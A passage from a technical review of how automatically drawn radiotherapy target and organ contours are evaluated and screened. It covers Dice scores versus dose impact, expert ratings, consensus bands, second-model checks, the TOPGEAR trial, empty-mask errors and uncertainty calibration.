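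Including extra tissue in the target can harm the patient even when it doesn't reduce coverage of the tumour. Poel, Rüfenacht and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of random outliers in auto-segmented targets on radiotherapy treatment plans*, studied glioblastoma, a brain tumour, using a CTV that combined the visible tumour and the swelling around it. Their networks sometimes marked small, separate patches of healthy brain far from the tumour as target. Of 120 planning volumes made from the networks' output, 56 contained at least one such patch.

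The researchers planned five of these cases with the island and again without it, adjusting the second contour so that both had the same Dice score. The islands did not affect coverage of the real target, but in three cases they clearly increased the dose to healthy brain. The five pairs show directly that contours with equal Dice scores can cause different harm, though five are too few to establish how often this happens.

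Studies also measure dose in different ways. *Evaluating deep learning auto-contouring for lung radiation therapy* found only eight lung studies that measured it. Some made new plans from the automatic contours, while others kept the existing plan and recalculated the dose inside the new contours. The second method is quicker, but it doesn't show what the patient would have received if nobody had corrected the contour.

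Dose can reveal a misplaced contour even when the volumes are similar. *External evaluation of a deep learning-based algorithm*, which covers visible lung tumours on scans taken at treatment, reports average volumes of 11.4 cm³ for automatic contours and 11.6 cm³ for reference contours. The average D98 was 50.7 Gy for the automatic contours and 53.6 Gy for the reference ones, presumably because some automatic contours extended into tissue outside the high-dose region.

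None of these methods can show whether the reference contour itself is right. If the expert also omitted the nodal region, a plan based on contour A would appear to cover the whole target.

### An expert's rating

Experts can consider factors that a formula leaves out, such as how close an error is to the high-dose region. In *Geometric accuracy and time efficiency evaluation of a deep learning auto-segmentation system*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well geometric measures predict such judgements in 50 patients with head and neck cancer. The software drew organs at risk but no targets. For each patient, one oncologist drew the reference contours and rated the automatic ones from 1 (needing major changes) to 5 (usable with no visible deviation).

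The team tested 28 correlations, one for Dice and one for the Hausdorff distance in each of 14 organs. They used Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, with 0 meaning the rankings are unrelated. The strongest correlation had a magnitude of 0.42, and only four remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Some organs show why Dice scores correlated only weakly with clinical ratings. The mandible had an average Dice score of only 0.41 but a rating of 3.58, slightly better than the brainstem, which had a Dice score of 0.87 and a rating of 3.46. The software often missed the upper end of the mandible. Chen and colleagues suggest that clinicians tolerate errors there but demand precision in the brainstem, where too much radiation can cause severe harm. However, only one oncologist rated each case, using an unvalidated scale, so some of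 the weak correlation may reflect inconsistent ratings. The study did not measure dose.

The mismatch between geometric similarity and physician acceptance was more striking for the heart, another organ at risk. In *The illusory correlation between geometrical similarity and physician satisfaction in heart auto‐segmentation*, Lee, Heo and colleagues (2026) compared a ready-made model with one trained on their own hospital's contours. Both had average Dice scores of about 0.95 in 30 patients. One oncologist accepted one contour from the ready-made model and 24 from the local model. An oncologist from another hospital accepted one and 17, respectively. Acceptance depended heavily on the top and bottom borders of the heart, which make up little of its volume. The upper and lower ends of a nodal CTV could cause the same problem.

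Geometric measures are better at identifying gross failures. In *Clinical acceptance and dosimetric impact of automatically delineated elective target* (Koteva, Eiben and colleagues, 2024), an oncologist reviewed automatic and manual contours of neck organs and a nodal target covering levels I to V, without knowing which contours were automatic. Of the 196 automatic contours with a Dice score of at least 0.8, the oncologist accepted 180 unchanged, and the other 16 needed only minor edits. Of the 72 scoring between 0.7 and 0.8, the oncologist accepted 39. Of the 30 scoring below 0.6, only two were acceptable and 23 needed major changes.

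Koteva and colleagues also planned treatment for 13 of the patients. For structures that were acceptable or needed minor edits, the median dose differences were below 5% of the 65 Gy prescription, which the team considered negligible. But 5% of 65 Gy is 3.25 Gy, and a shortfall of that size could matter in a nodal target prescribed 54 Gy.

Ratings can also miss a consistent error. In *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, blinded reviewers rated the automatic targets acceptable or better in 91% of patients, but the median automatic CTV was 54.2 cm³, compared with 68.3 cm³ for the conventional one. Each contour may have looked reasonable on its own even though the software consistently drew smaller targets.

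Baroudi and colleagues point out that raters in these studies often lack the examination findings, endoscopy and other scans they would have in the clinic.

### Setting tolerances by site and direction

A tolerance for a CTV needs to treat a missing region differently from a misplaced edge. If the protocol requires level IV on the right, as it does for the tonsil patient, leaving it out is an error even if the level is small and the scores are good. A hospital can list the required regions for each disease and stage, and check that each one is present before measuring anything.

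Several teams base the tolerance for edges on differences between experts. The rectal cancer study used the 95th percentile of the distances between two oncologists' contours, calculated separately for each structure. Hosny and colleagues used the 75th percentile, which came to 1.9 mm. A lower percentile is stricter, and at the 75th, a quarter of the differences between experts would count as errors.

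This approach is fair to the software, but it allows the largest errors where experts disagree most, and those errors may still harm the patient. *Segment Anything Pancreas* (2026) uses tolerances of 3 and 5 mm but states that they describe agreement and are not thresholds for clinical acceptance. A hospital can test a proposed tolerance by moving the contour by that distance, making a new plan and checking the dose to the reference target and nearby organs. *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* explains that the acceptable tolerance varies by location because a small error where the dose changes steeply can matter more than a larger one in a region of uniform low dose.

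The tolerance should also depend on the direction of the error. Software can give each point on the contour a signed distance from the reference, negative inside it and positive outside. For the tonsil patient, a hospital might accept 3 mm of extra tissue towards the neck muscles, but less towards the parotid gland and less still for an inward error beside the tumour. A wide PTV margin can cover some contouring errors, but this leaves less of the margin for patient movement.

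Some tests combine missed and extra tissue in one score and give missed tissue more weight. In the 500 cm³ example, contour A misses 15 cm³ and contour B adds 63 cm³, so A scores worse only if each missed cubic centimetre counts more than 4.2 times as much as an extra one. Doctors would struggle to agree on the weight, and any fixed weight would still let a contour pass if the nodal region it missed were small enough. Separate limits for missed and extra tissue, with a list of regions that must be included, are easier to defend.

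Hospitals should also average the signed errors over many patients. An edge 2 mm too far in may be within tolerance for one patient, but the same error in every patient means the software draws targets too small.

### When no single contour is correct

A Dice score normally compares the software's contour with one reference contour. *From Vision to Context* (2026), a review of prompt-guided target contouring, notes that a close match may therefore not reflect how another oncologist would draw the target. A hospital with several expert contours of the same patient can instead calculate the fraction of experts who included each voxel. An acceptable contour then includes every voxel that at least 90% of the experts included and excludes any that fewer than 10% included.

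Experts' contours can vary more on some parts of a tumour's surface than on others. For one visible lung tumour in *Deep learning-assisted interactive contouring of lung cancer*, the middle 80% of the experts' contours lay within 3 mm of one another over most of the surface, but spread over 18 mm at the lower end. A uniform 3 mm tolerance would reject many reasonable contours at that end.

In *E pluribus unum*, Lin, Wahid and colleagues (2023) collected contours of five cases, including several CTVs, from four to 15 recognised experts per case. They combined them with STAPLE, an algorithm that gives more weight to the contours it estimates to be more reliable. Their pass mark was the median Dice score between pairs of experts. This is somewhat lenient, because a consensus smooths out individual quirks and is usually easier to match than another person's contour.

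Combined contours from three to five less specialised participants met the standard for most structures, so a small hospital might not need famous experts to build a reference. An exception was the high-risk CTV in a tonsil cancer case, where even the consensus of all the less specialised participants did not meet the standard because it included more tissue than the experts' version.

A band also reproduces any mistake that most of its experts share. Nearly all the oncologists included the nodes behind the throat for the tonsil patient, so those nodes would fall within the core, and a contour that followed the Danish guideline by leaving them out would fail.

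The band can also mislead when experts choose between two distinct options. If half of them include level IV and half stop at the bottom of level III, a contour that ends midway through level IV lies inside the band, although none of them would draw it. So the hospital needs to decide which levels to treat before building the band, and then use only contours from experts who treated those levels.

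## Screening contours by computer: predicted quality and second contours

A new patient has no reference contour, so a screening program needs a substitute. It can apply simple rules and statistics from past patients, estimate the quality with a trained model, or draw a second contour and measure how much the two disagree. Each method then passes the contour or flags it for review. Sensitivity is the share of faulty contours that the screen flags, and specificity is the share of sound contours that it passes. Moving the flagging threshold raises one and lowers the other.

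### Rules and shape statistics

The simplest rules need no data from past patients. The program counts the voxels in the mask, and zero means the structure is missing. It also looks for slices without an outline between the top and bottom of the contour, and counts the separate pieces. These rules are crude, but the gap rule would have caught the ten slices deleted from the cervical CTV in the Texas experiment, and a piece count would have caught the stray patches of healthy brain in the glioblastoma study. Piece counts need more care with nodal targets, which can properly consist of several parts.

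Shape statistics need an archive of approved contours. The program measures each archived contour's volume, length and position relative to a landmark, then flags a new contour if its measurements fall outside the usual range. Brooks, Tryggestad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-based quality assurance of a comprehensive set of organ at risk contours*, built such a screen for head and neck organs from 490 accurate sets of contours.

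A common range is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which contains about 95% of values if they follow a bell curve. Each measurement then flags about 5% of good contours. With ten unrelated measurements, the chance that a good contour triggers at least one flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A wider range lowers that chance but misses more errors. *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review* (Poel, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) cites a statistical system for organs at risk that found 94% of errors that researchers had introduced by hand and 85% of major errors, but only 37% of minor ones.

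A more basic difficulty for CTVs is that shape statistics find unusual contours, which are only sometimes the wrong ones. If the software leaves out level IV for the tonsil patient, the remaining contour has the volume and shape of an ordinary neck CTV for less advanced disease, so it falls within every range. A correct CTV in a patient with unusual anatomy may fall outside several of them.

### Predicting quality without a reference

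To build a quality-prediction model, developers calculate the Dice score of each training contour against a reference contour, then train a network to estimate that score from the scan and the contour. For a new patient, the network can estimate the score without a reference.

Chen, Men and colleagues (2020), in *CNN-Based Quality Assurance for Automatic Segmentation of Breast Cancer in Radiotherapy*, tried this on a real target. They used data from 680 patients with early breast cancer, whose CTV was most of the breast tissue on one side. One network drew the CTV, and another graded the contour on each CT slice as good (a Dice score of at least 0.95), medium (0.8 to 0.95) or bad (below 0.8). The grading network received the CT slice, the first network's p for each pixel and a map of how close each p was to 0.5. In 80 test patients, its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity,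 was 0.97 for good slices, 0.94 for medium and 0.89 for bad. Grading took about two seconds per patient, while a physician needed about ten minutes to review the CTV.

The team also tested the grading network with only some of its inputs. Given the CT slice alone, it still reached 0.83 for bad slices, even though it had no information about the contour. It had presumably learned which slices the first network usually draws badly, which is useful to know but little help in finding a rare error on an easy slice. The full version is limited in a different way, because the p values describe the first network's contour and no longer apply once a clinician has edited it.

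An average error can also make a quality predictor look better than it is. Isaksson, Summers and colleagues (2022), in *Quality assurance for automatically generated contours with additional deep learning*, trained a model on 60 MRI scans of the prostate with 80 automatic contours. Its estimates of the Dice score were off by 0.020 on average, but guessing the mean every time was off by only 0.016, because all 80 contours scored between 0.847 and 0.943. Unlike a constant guess, the model had some ability to rank the contours from worse to better, with a rank correlation of 0.42.

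Isaksson and colleagues also report that the model distinguished acceptable from unacceptable contours 99.6% of the time. Of the 480 cases tested, 320 were artificial failures, such as random noise or a mask filling the whole image, 80 were the experts' own contours, and 80 were automatic contours, none of them bad. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well the model detects plausible but moderately wrong contours, which reviewers most need help with. Among the artificial failures, the model did worst on empty masks, predicting an average Dice score of 0.317 when the true value was zero, though this was low enough to count as a correct rejection.

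Most hospitals' archives contain few bad contours, which makes it hard to train a model to recognise them. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Quality assurance of organs-at-risk delineation in radiotherapy*, trained a classifier on good contours only and had it reject any that looked different. For five chest organs, its balanced accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.91 to 0.98 for a conventional network trained on both good and bad contours. The test set had only 12 patients. The team added 2,634 faulty contours by shifting, enlarging or shrinking good ones, but real errors are seldom so uniform.

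Newer models also estimate their own reliability. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed one for prostate radiotherapy in which staff adapt the treatment at each session and have little time for checks.

Even a perfect predictor would have the same faults as the score it predicts. Contour A in the earlier example had a Dice score of 0.985 although it was missing a nodal region, so a model that predicted this score exactly would pass the contour.

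### Comparing with a second contour

The most direct substitute for a reference is another model's contour. In *Automated Quality Assurance of OAR Contouring for Lung Cancer*, Men, Geng and colleagues (2020) used this method to check contours of chest organs in a lung cancer trial. They trained a network on carefully checked contours, then ran it on 20 further patients whose contours investigators had also checked, to measure how far the network normally departs from a good contour. They set one pass mark for Dice score and another for Hausdorff distance, each 1.96 standard deviations worse than the average agreement, and passed any slice that met either mark. They then ran the network on 20 test patients and compared its contours with those the trial's hospitals had submitted.

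Heart contours had to reach a Dice score of 0.89 on each slice, but oesophagus contours only 0.44, because the network producing the second contours drew the oesophagus poorly. Even with this loose threshold, the screen found slices with missing contours and flagged 98% of the 42 faulty oesophagus slices. It also flagged 8% of the 4,079 sound ones, or roughly 330. Only about one flag in nine marked a real error, despite the screen's high sensitivity and specificity, because faulty slices were rare.

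An early study screened contours of the salivary glands, which are organs at risk. Researchers trained a network on 735 scans from one hospital and compared its contours with clinicians' contours from 62 patients in the EORTC-1219-DAHANCA-29 head and neck cancer trial. They flagged any gland whose agreement was more than one standard deviation worse than average, which for the parotid meant a Dice score below 0.75 or a Hausdorff distance above 14.6 mm. The screen flagged 19 of 124 parotid contours, but reviewers found only five of these sub-optimal. Many of the false alarms came from the network's mistakes, for instance where diseased nodes pressed on the gland or the CT had an unusual slice thickness.

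The researchers also reviewed 19 of the 105 parotid contours that had passed, and found two sub-optimal. The screen had flagged five other sub-optimal contours, so they calculated a sensitivity of 0.71 (five of seven). That figure leaves out any sub-optimal contours among the 86 that passed without review. If two in 19 is typical, about 11 of the 105 were sub-optimal, and the screen flagged five of about 16, a sensitivity nearer 0.3. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but the screen may have missed most of the sub-optimal parotid contours.

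Rhee, Anakwenze Akinfenwa and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system*, tested the method on targets as well as organs in women with cervical cancer. One system drew the contours for clinical use, and another drew contours to check them. Of the 11 measures of disagreement they compared, surface Dice with a tolerance of 1 to 3 mm worked best. The Hausdorff measures did poorly, and for the nodes beside the aorta, HD95 detected no faulty contours at the automatically selected threshold.

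With a 2 mm tolerance, the cost of higher sensitivity was much greater for nodal targets than for the kidneys.

| Threshold set for | Nodal CTV: faulty flagged / sound passed | Para-aortic nodes: faulty flagged / sound passed | Kidneys: faulty flagged / sound passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall accuracy | 78% / 97% | 68% / 95% | 90% / 99% |
| At least 90% sensitivity | 91% / 74% | 90% / 56% | 90% / 99% |
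| At least 95% sensitivity | 96% / 59% | 95% / 46% | 95% / 97% |

Rhee and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are probably too good. The checking system had trained on 49 of the 87 scans used in the test, so its contours on those scans were unusually accurate and caused few false alarms. Trainee doctors had drawn most of the faulty contours on purpose, because the clinical software had not produced enough.

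### The TOPGEAR trial

The most convincing test of computer screening for a CTV comes from TOPGEAR, an international trial of chemoradiotherapy before surgery for stomach cancer. The trial's protocol defined the CTV by anatomy, and reviewers had checked some of the contours by hand. In *Automated Clinical Target Volume Contour Quality Assurance for the TROG 08.08 TOPGEAR*, presented in September 2025, Chlap, Lee and colleagues built a screen from only ten training patients, because a new trial would have few contours to learn from.

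Five oncologists contoured the CTV in each of the ten patients and held a workshop to make sure they were following the protocol. The team merged the five versions with STAPLE and trained a U-Net on the merged contours. The U-Net received the CT and a map of the stomach, duodenum and pancreas that other software had drawn. A second network learned how the five oncologists differed and predicted a band of acceptable positions for the edge of the CTV. The screen then measured how far a submitted contour lay outside the band.

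The team used 33 further patients to choose a measure and a threshold. The best measure was how far a contour fell inside the band, or how much too small it was. They set the threshold to catch at least 90% of protocol violations, then applied it unchanged to 50 new patients. These patients had 83 CTVs, since some had both a rejected contour and a corrected one. The screen flagged 31 of the 34 violations and 19 of the 49 contours that met the protocol.

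*Development of an automated contour quality assurance tool for the TROG 08.08* (Chlap, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, which used the area that all five oncologists included and the area that at least one of them included. That version flagged 31 of 33 failing CTVs and 15 of 32 passing ones, but the team had chosen its threshold on those same contours. The later result is more trustworthy because the test patients were new, but it is based on only 34 violations, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 98%.

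The tool has since screened all 213 CTVs that the trial team could retrieve. It missed seven violations and flagged 52 acceptable contours, a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 62%. This set probably includes patients from the earlier work, so the result is not fully independent confirmation. In *Advances in Automated Quality Assurance*, a summary for the American Society for Radiation Oncology, Wu suggests that the method could halve the number of manual reviews. In the test set, however, it would have sent 50 of 83 contours to a reviewer.

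Most of the flagged contours were too small. This matches what human reviewers found, but it also follows from the measure, which ignores contours that are too large. A hospital worried about irradiating too much bowel or kidney would need a separate limit for oversized contours.

It is unclear whether the violations harmed patients. In a later review of 219 cases, median survival was 50.6 months when the CTV met the protocol and 30.1 months when it did not, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial found no survival benefit from adding chemoradiotherapy, so it was poorly suited to detecting an effect of better contours.

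Clinicians drew all the contours that the software screened. TOPGEAR therefore shows that software can check a CTV against a protocol, but not how well it would catch errors made by other software.

### When a missing measurement counts as a pass

A screen can also fail because of how it handles missing data. Moon, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours*, examined two screening modules at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. Both sorted automatic contours of head and neck organs into those that could pass and those that needed review. The archive held 3,968 records from 992 organ contours, each drawn by a network at four stages of its training.

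In 1,167 of the records the mask was empty, although the clinician's contour was not. Both modules passed every one of them.

| Organ masks in the archive | Records | Passed by one module | Passed by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1,167 | 1,167 | 1,167 |
| Not empty, no error by the computer's definition | 1,837 | 354 | 358 |
| Not empty, error by the computer's definition | 964 | 3 | 9 |

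The cause was the definition of an error. One of its rules recorded an error if the dose inside the automatic contour differed by more than 20% from the dose inside the clinician's contour. An empty mask contains no tissue and so has no dose to compare, and the rule counted a missing value as no error. The definition also included a combined score based on dose and geometry, which treated missing values the same way. Every empty mask was therefore recorded as free of error.

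The problem did not show in the usual statistics. The modules sent 99.7% and 99.1% of the 964 records counted as errors to review. They also passed about 38% of all records, an apparent saving of work, but three quarters of those passes were empty masks. Leaving out four structures whose measurements were often unavailable did not solve the problem, because 207 empty masks remained and still made up more than a third of the passes.

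Moon and colleagues then repeated the test under controlled conditions with OpenKBP, a public collection of head and neck treatment plans. They made faulty versions of seven organs' contours by shifting, shrinking, enlarging, cutting or emptying them, and trained a new screen to sort them. In 100 test patients, the screen passed all 544 contours that had become empty. It was still reasonably good at sorting contours overall, rating the faulty one as riskier 83% of the time when given one contour with a recorded error and one without.

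The remedy is a rule, separate from the risk score, that lets a contour pass only if its mask is not empty and the program can calculate every measurement it needs. A person reviews any contour that fails either this rule or the screen. Of the contours the screen would have passed in the OpenKBP test, the rule stopped all 544 with empty masks and kept the other 1,034, lowering the share passed from 26.4% to 17.3%. At the Mayo Clinic, the share would have fallen from about 38% to 9%.

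Tightening the threshold removed usable contours before empty masks, because the screen gave the empty masks its lowest risk scores. Checking only for empty masks is also not enough. When the researchers hid the dose measurements for 218 intact contours, the screen still passed 133 of them, while the full rule sent all 218 to review.

The team also trained two screens differently, one only on contours with complete measurements and the other with "unavailable" as a separate outcome alongside "error" and "no error". Neither passed any of 1,297 empty masks, but the first depended on how the program filled in missing values, and both caught fewer errors in organs they had not been trained on. The explicit rule is simpler and has neither weakness.

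These numbers do not show how often clinical software returns an empty mask. The Mayo records included output from an early stage of training, nobody re-examined the original masks, and Moon and colleagues created nearly all the empty OpenKBP masks themselves. The errors were also defined by computer rather than judged by a clinician.

An entirely empty CTV would stop planning, so somebody would notice it. But software may draw each lymph node level as a separate structure and then merge them. If the level IV mask were empty for the tonsil patient, the merged CTV would still contain many voxels and every measurement would still be available. The rule therefore has to run on each required level before the merge.

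### Ranking errors by dose

None of these screens accounts for how an error would change the dose. Making a new plan for every doubtful contour would take too long, so Poel and colleagues used a network that predicts the dose a plan would deliver.

The network takes the CT, the target and the organ contours and estimates the dose at every point. The program then enlarges and shrinks each organ's contour by a typical contouring error and calculates how much the organ's mean and maximum dose change. Suppose an organ has a limit of 54 Gy. If its predicted maximum rises from 20 to 22 Gy when the contour grows, an error of that size is unimportant. If the maximum rises from 52 to 56 Gy, a person should check the contour. The program combines the dose result with a second result, which measures how much the contour differs from one drawn by another model. It gives each result no points for green,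 one for yellow and three for red, and raises a flag if the total is three or more.

The team altered 507 contours of brain organs by hand, from 30 patients with glioblastoma, and tested the system on them. To find out which contours were critical, they made new plans from the altered contours and applied fixed limits for dose and geometry. The system flagged 173 of the 180 critical contours. The seven it missed included an optic nerve and a cochlea. It flagged 317 of the 507 contours in all, so most still went to a reviewer.

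The same method would not work for a CTV without a major change. The dose network takes the target as an input and predicts a high dose wherever the target is. If the CTV omits level IV, the predicted high-dose region omits it too, and the nearby organs may appear safer.

A second target contour avoids this problem. In a breast cancer trial, *Automated contouring and statistical process control for plan quality* used software to draw the breast CTV and the nearby nodes, then measured the dose that each submitted plan gave to these contours. Two physicians reviewed the five plans (5%) that fell outside the usual range. One needed editing, two were acceptable variations, and two had poor automatic contours. The dose to the nodes varied more than the dose to the breast, so the nodes needed their own limits. The physicians reviewed only the flagged plans, so the number of faulty plans that passed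 is unknown.

### When both contours are wrong

A second contour exposes an error only if the second model does not repeat it. If the second model repeats a share q of the first model's errors, comparing the contours can catch at most 1 − q of them. If the models' errors are unrelated and the second model makes a given mistake in 5% of patients, q is 0.05 and the limit is 95%. If both models learned the same mistake, q is close to 1 and their agreement is almost no evidence that the contour is free of it.

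The Mayo modules illustrate both situations. Apart from the empty masks, one passed three faulty contours and the other passed nine, with no overlap. Requiring both modules to pass a contour would have stopped all 12, but not the 1,167 empty masks, because both modules had the same flaw in how they treated missing data.

For CTVs, q is likely to be high for two reasons. First, doctors may use pathology and operative findings to draw a target, according to the review *AI in Proton Therapy Treatment Planning*, and two networks given only the CT both lack this information. Second, networks can learn the same habits from their training contours. Two networks trained on contours like those the senior oncologists drew for the tonsil patient would probably both include the nodes behind the throat, against the guideline.

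It is less clear whether a second contour would catch errors caused by poor images. ESTRO (2025) published a report on an organ-contouring model whose surface Dice score for the oral cavity was 0.83 on ordinary scans but 0.78 on scans with metal artefacts, perhaps because the training data contained too few such scans. A second model trained on similar data would probably struggle with the same patients, but it might well make errors in different places, and the disagreement between the two contours would then reveal the problem.

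The usual way to keep two models from failing in the same way is to make them as different as possible. Rhee and colleagues trained their two systems on separate patients and argue that, even if both fail, they are very unlikely to fail in the same way. Their evidence is an earlier study of healthy organs in the head and neck. However, both training sets followed the same contouring guideline, so any fault in the guideline would affect both.

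*Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning to Improve Global Access* (Court, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Radiation Planning Assistant checks most organ contours with a second model of a different design or with a different kind of algorithm. The system uses only one model for targets, because its developers thought a disagreement between two models would more likely reflect a difference in treatment philosophy than an error. Their results support this view. Three of four oncologists considered the automatic nodal CTVs usable, with minor edits at most, in 72% to 100% of cases, but the fourth considered them usable in only 12%.

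A second model trained elsewhere may flag every difference in local practice, while one trained on the hospital's own contours will reproduce that hospital's habits. TOPGEAR offers the best solution so far, because its model was trained on contours that five oncologists had agreed on under a written protocol. Disagreement with that model at least suggests a departure from the protocol. The approach requires such a protocol and new training contours that follow it.

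A different design without different training data probably helps less. In *Image-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Quality Assurance of Organ-at-Risk Segmentations in Radiotherapy*, Dronne, Clark and colleagues (2026) have a network redraw the contour under test, guided by the CT, and look for places where the new version differs. This can show where an organ's contour is wrong, but the network still learns what a normal contour looks like from its training examples. Poel and colleagues stress that their two layers should be independent, yet the dose network's 90 training plans included 50 patients from the contouring model's data. *Clinical target volume delineation quality assurance for MRI-guided prostate radiotherapy* checks prostate CTVs with repeated predictions from a single network, which all share the same training data.

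Giving a second model different inputs can supply information the first model lacked, provided those inputs contain new information about the patient. The organ map in TOPGEAR came from the same CT, so it made the anatomy easier to use but added no new facts about the patient. A second model that also received the PET scan could have drawn attention to the 7 mm node in the tonsil patient's level IV, if the PET and CT were well registered.

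Neither Rhee and colleagues nor the TOPGEAR team reports q for a CTV, but a hospital can estimate it by collecting target contours that needed major correction, running the second model on the same scans and counting how often it makes the same mistake. The hospital should count separately the patients whose corrections were based on a report rather than a scan, because a second image-based model is least likely to help in those cases.

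## Measuring how uncertain the model is

Developers can estimate how reliable the network's contour is at each point instead of drawing a second contour. They usually display the result as an uncertainty map, an image of the model's uncertainty at each voxel. The reviewer can then concentrate on the least certain parts. This helps only if most of the errors are there, which is harder to establish for a CTV than for an organ.

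### Why the output value is not enough

The network already gives each voxel a value p, which is at best an estimate of what the training clinicians would have drawn, and often a poor one. A value of 0.98 therefore doesn't reliably mean a 98% chance of being right. *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (Brioso, Mondo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the confidence of modern networks often doesn't match how frequently they are right.

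Training explains part of this. For a voxel inside the clinician's contour, raising z from 2 to 4 lowers the cross-entropy penalty from 0.13 to 0.02, even though the voxel was already classified correctly. A network large enough to nearly memorise its training contours keeps lowering this penalty by pushing p towards 0 or 1, and is then more confident on new patients than its accuracy justifies.

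The value of p can also be misleading when a scan is unlike the training scans. The network calculates weighted sums for any image it receives, and the formula turns the resulting z into a p, but neither step detects the difference. If no patient in the training data had a muscle flap in the throat, the network may still give the flap a p of 0.99 or 0.01.

### Ambiguous data and gaps in the model's knowledge

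Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. The image may be noisy, the boundary may be blurred, or clinicians may draw the same region differently. More training patients of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, such as that over the muscle flap, comes from what the model has not learned, and more patients of the right kind will reduce it.

For a CTV, aleatoric uncertainty arises partly from information that the network never receives. If the pathologist's findings put the tumour bed in the 64 Gy volume for 30% of patients whose postoperative CTs look alike, a CT-only network can do no better than output a probability of 0.3 there.

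A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. If several models contour the same scan, software can average their p values and calculate the entropy of the average, called the total entropy. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models leaves the mutual information, which measures how much the models disagree:

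mutual information = H(average p) − average of H(p)

Suppose five models all give a voxel 0.6, or three of them give it 1 and two give it 0.

| | All five give 0.6 | Three give 1, two give 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average p | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total entropy | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Average entropy of the individual models | 0.97 bits | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.97 bits |
| Standard deviation of p | 0 | 0.55 |

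When all five models give a voxel 0.6, they predict that clinicians would be divided, so the reviewer should turn to the guideline or the patient's record. When three give 1 and two give 0, the predictions conflict although each is certain, which suggests that the training data did not establish how to draw the target for such a patient. Both voxels average 0.6, so a map of total entropy shows them in the same colour. Brioso and colleagues use total entropy, as do Yan and colleagues, who call it epistemic uncertainty although it includes both kinds of uncertainty.

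Neither measure detects a mistake that all the models share. If few training patients needed level IV, all five models might give it a probability of 0.05 in the tonsil patient. The total entropy would be only 0.29 bits and the mutual information zero, so the map would show little uncertainty where the contour is wrong.

### Dropout and ensembles

To measure disagreement, the software needs several outputs for the same scan. Monte Carlo dropout gets them from a single network. During training, dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's internal values at each step, so that its output does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same scan through the network perhaps 30 or 50 times. Each run switches off different values and produces a slightly different map of p.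 The software averages the maps and calculates the spread at each voxel.

The theory behind this is Bayesian. Many sets of weights would fit the training data about equally well, and ideally the software would average the predictions of all of them, giving more plausible sets more influence. That calculation is too large to do exactly, so each dropout run serves as an approximate random draw from the plausible sets. The approximation depends on choices such as the dropout rate. A higher rate generally widens the spread of predictions even when the true uncertainty is no greater, so the spread means little until someone has compared it with actual errors.

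An ensemble uses several separately trained networks. nnU-Net, a widely used program that configures and trains U-Nets automatically, produces one as a by-product of cross-validation. It divides the training patients into, for example, five groups and trains five networks, each leaving out a different group. These networks are not fully independent, because any two of them share three quarters of their training patients, or almost nine tenths if there are ten groups. They also have the same design and learned from the same clinicians. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a contour is correct, for the same reasons that apply to second models in general.

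Brioso and colleagues also tested two methods that need less computation. A checkpoint ensemble saves several versions of one network during a single training run and averages their outputs. Test-time augmentation keeps the network fixed and changes the scan. They rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it by up to five voxels and altered its brightness by up to 10%, and the software reversed the rotations and shifts before averaging the outputs. Test-time augmentation shows how sensitive the contour is to small changes in the image, but gives little evidence of whether the network has learned the right rule.

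### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the voxels to which it gives 0.7, about 70% should lie inside the reference contour. To test this, developers sort voxels into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

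expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of voxels) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If half of the voxels have a confidence of 0.90 but an accuracy of 0.84, and the other half have a confidence and accuracy of 0.70, the error is 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03. Most voxels in a scan lie far from the target and are easy to classify, so including them would give almost any network a low error. Brioso and colleagues therefore counted only voxels within 15 mm of the predicted or reference contour.

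The study's target was a real CTV, the lymph nodes and spleen of patients with blood cancers who were about to receive a donor transplant. The spleen is a visible organ, but the nodal part is drawn according to guidelines. The experiment used 45 patients and was repeated four times, each time training on 40 and testing on the other five.

| Method | Average Dice score | Expected calibration error |
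|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.838 | 0.062 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 0.838 | 0.031 |
| One network, test-time augmentation | 0.837 | 0.042 |
| Five-network ensemble | 0.843 | 0.058 |
| Five-network ensemble, temperature scaling | 0.843 | 0.031 |

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw output z by a single constant T before converting it to a probability p. With T = 2, a z of 2 becomes 1, and p falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Temperature scaling halved the calibration error, while training five networks instead of one barely changed it.

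The improvement is limited. Dividing every z by the same number doesn't move any voxel across the 0.5 threshold, so the contour stays the same. In a single network, it also doesn't change the ranking of voxels by uncertainty, so a reviewer who checks the most uncertain 5% will look at the same places as before. Scaling can change the ranking when software averages several networks. Brioso and colleagues found that uncertainty matched errors best when they combined scaling with the checkpoint ensemble. They measured the match by the overlap between the errors and the most uncertain voxels, up to 5% of the total.

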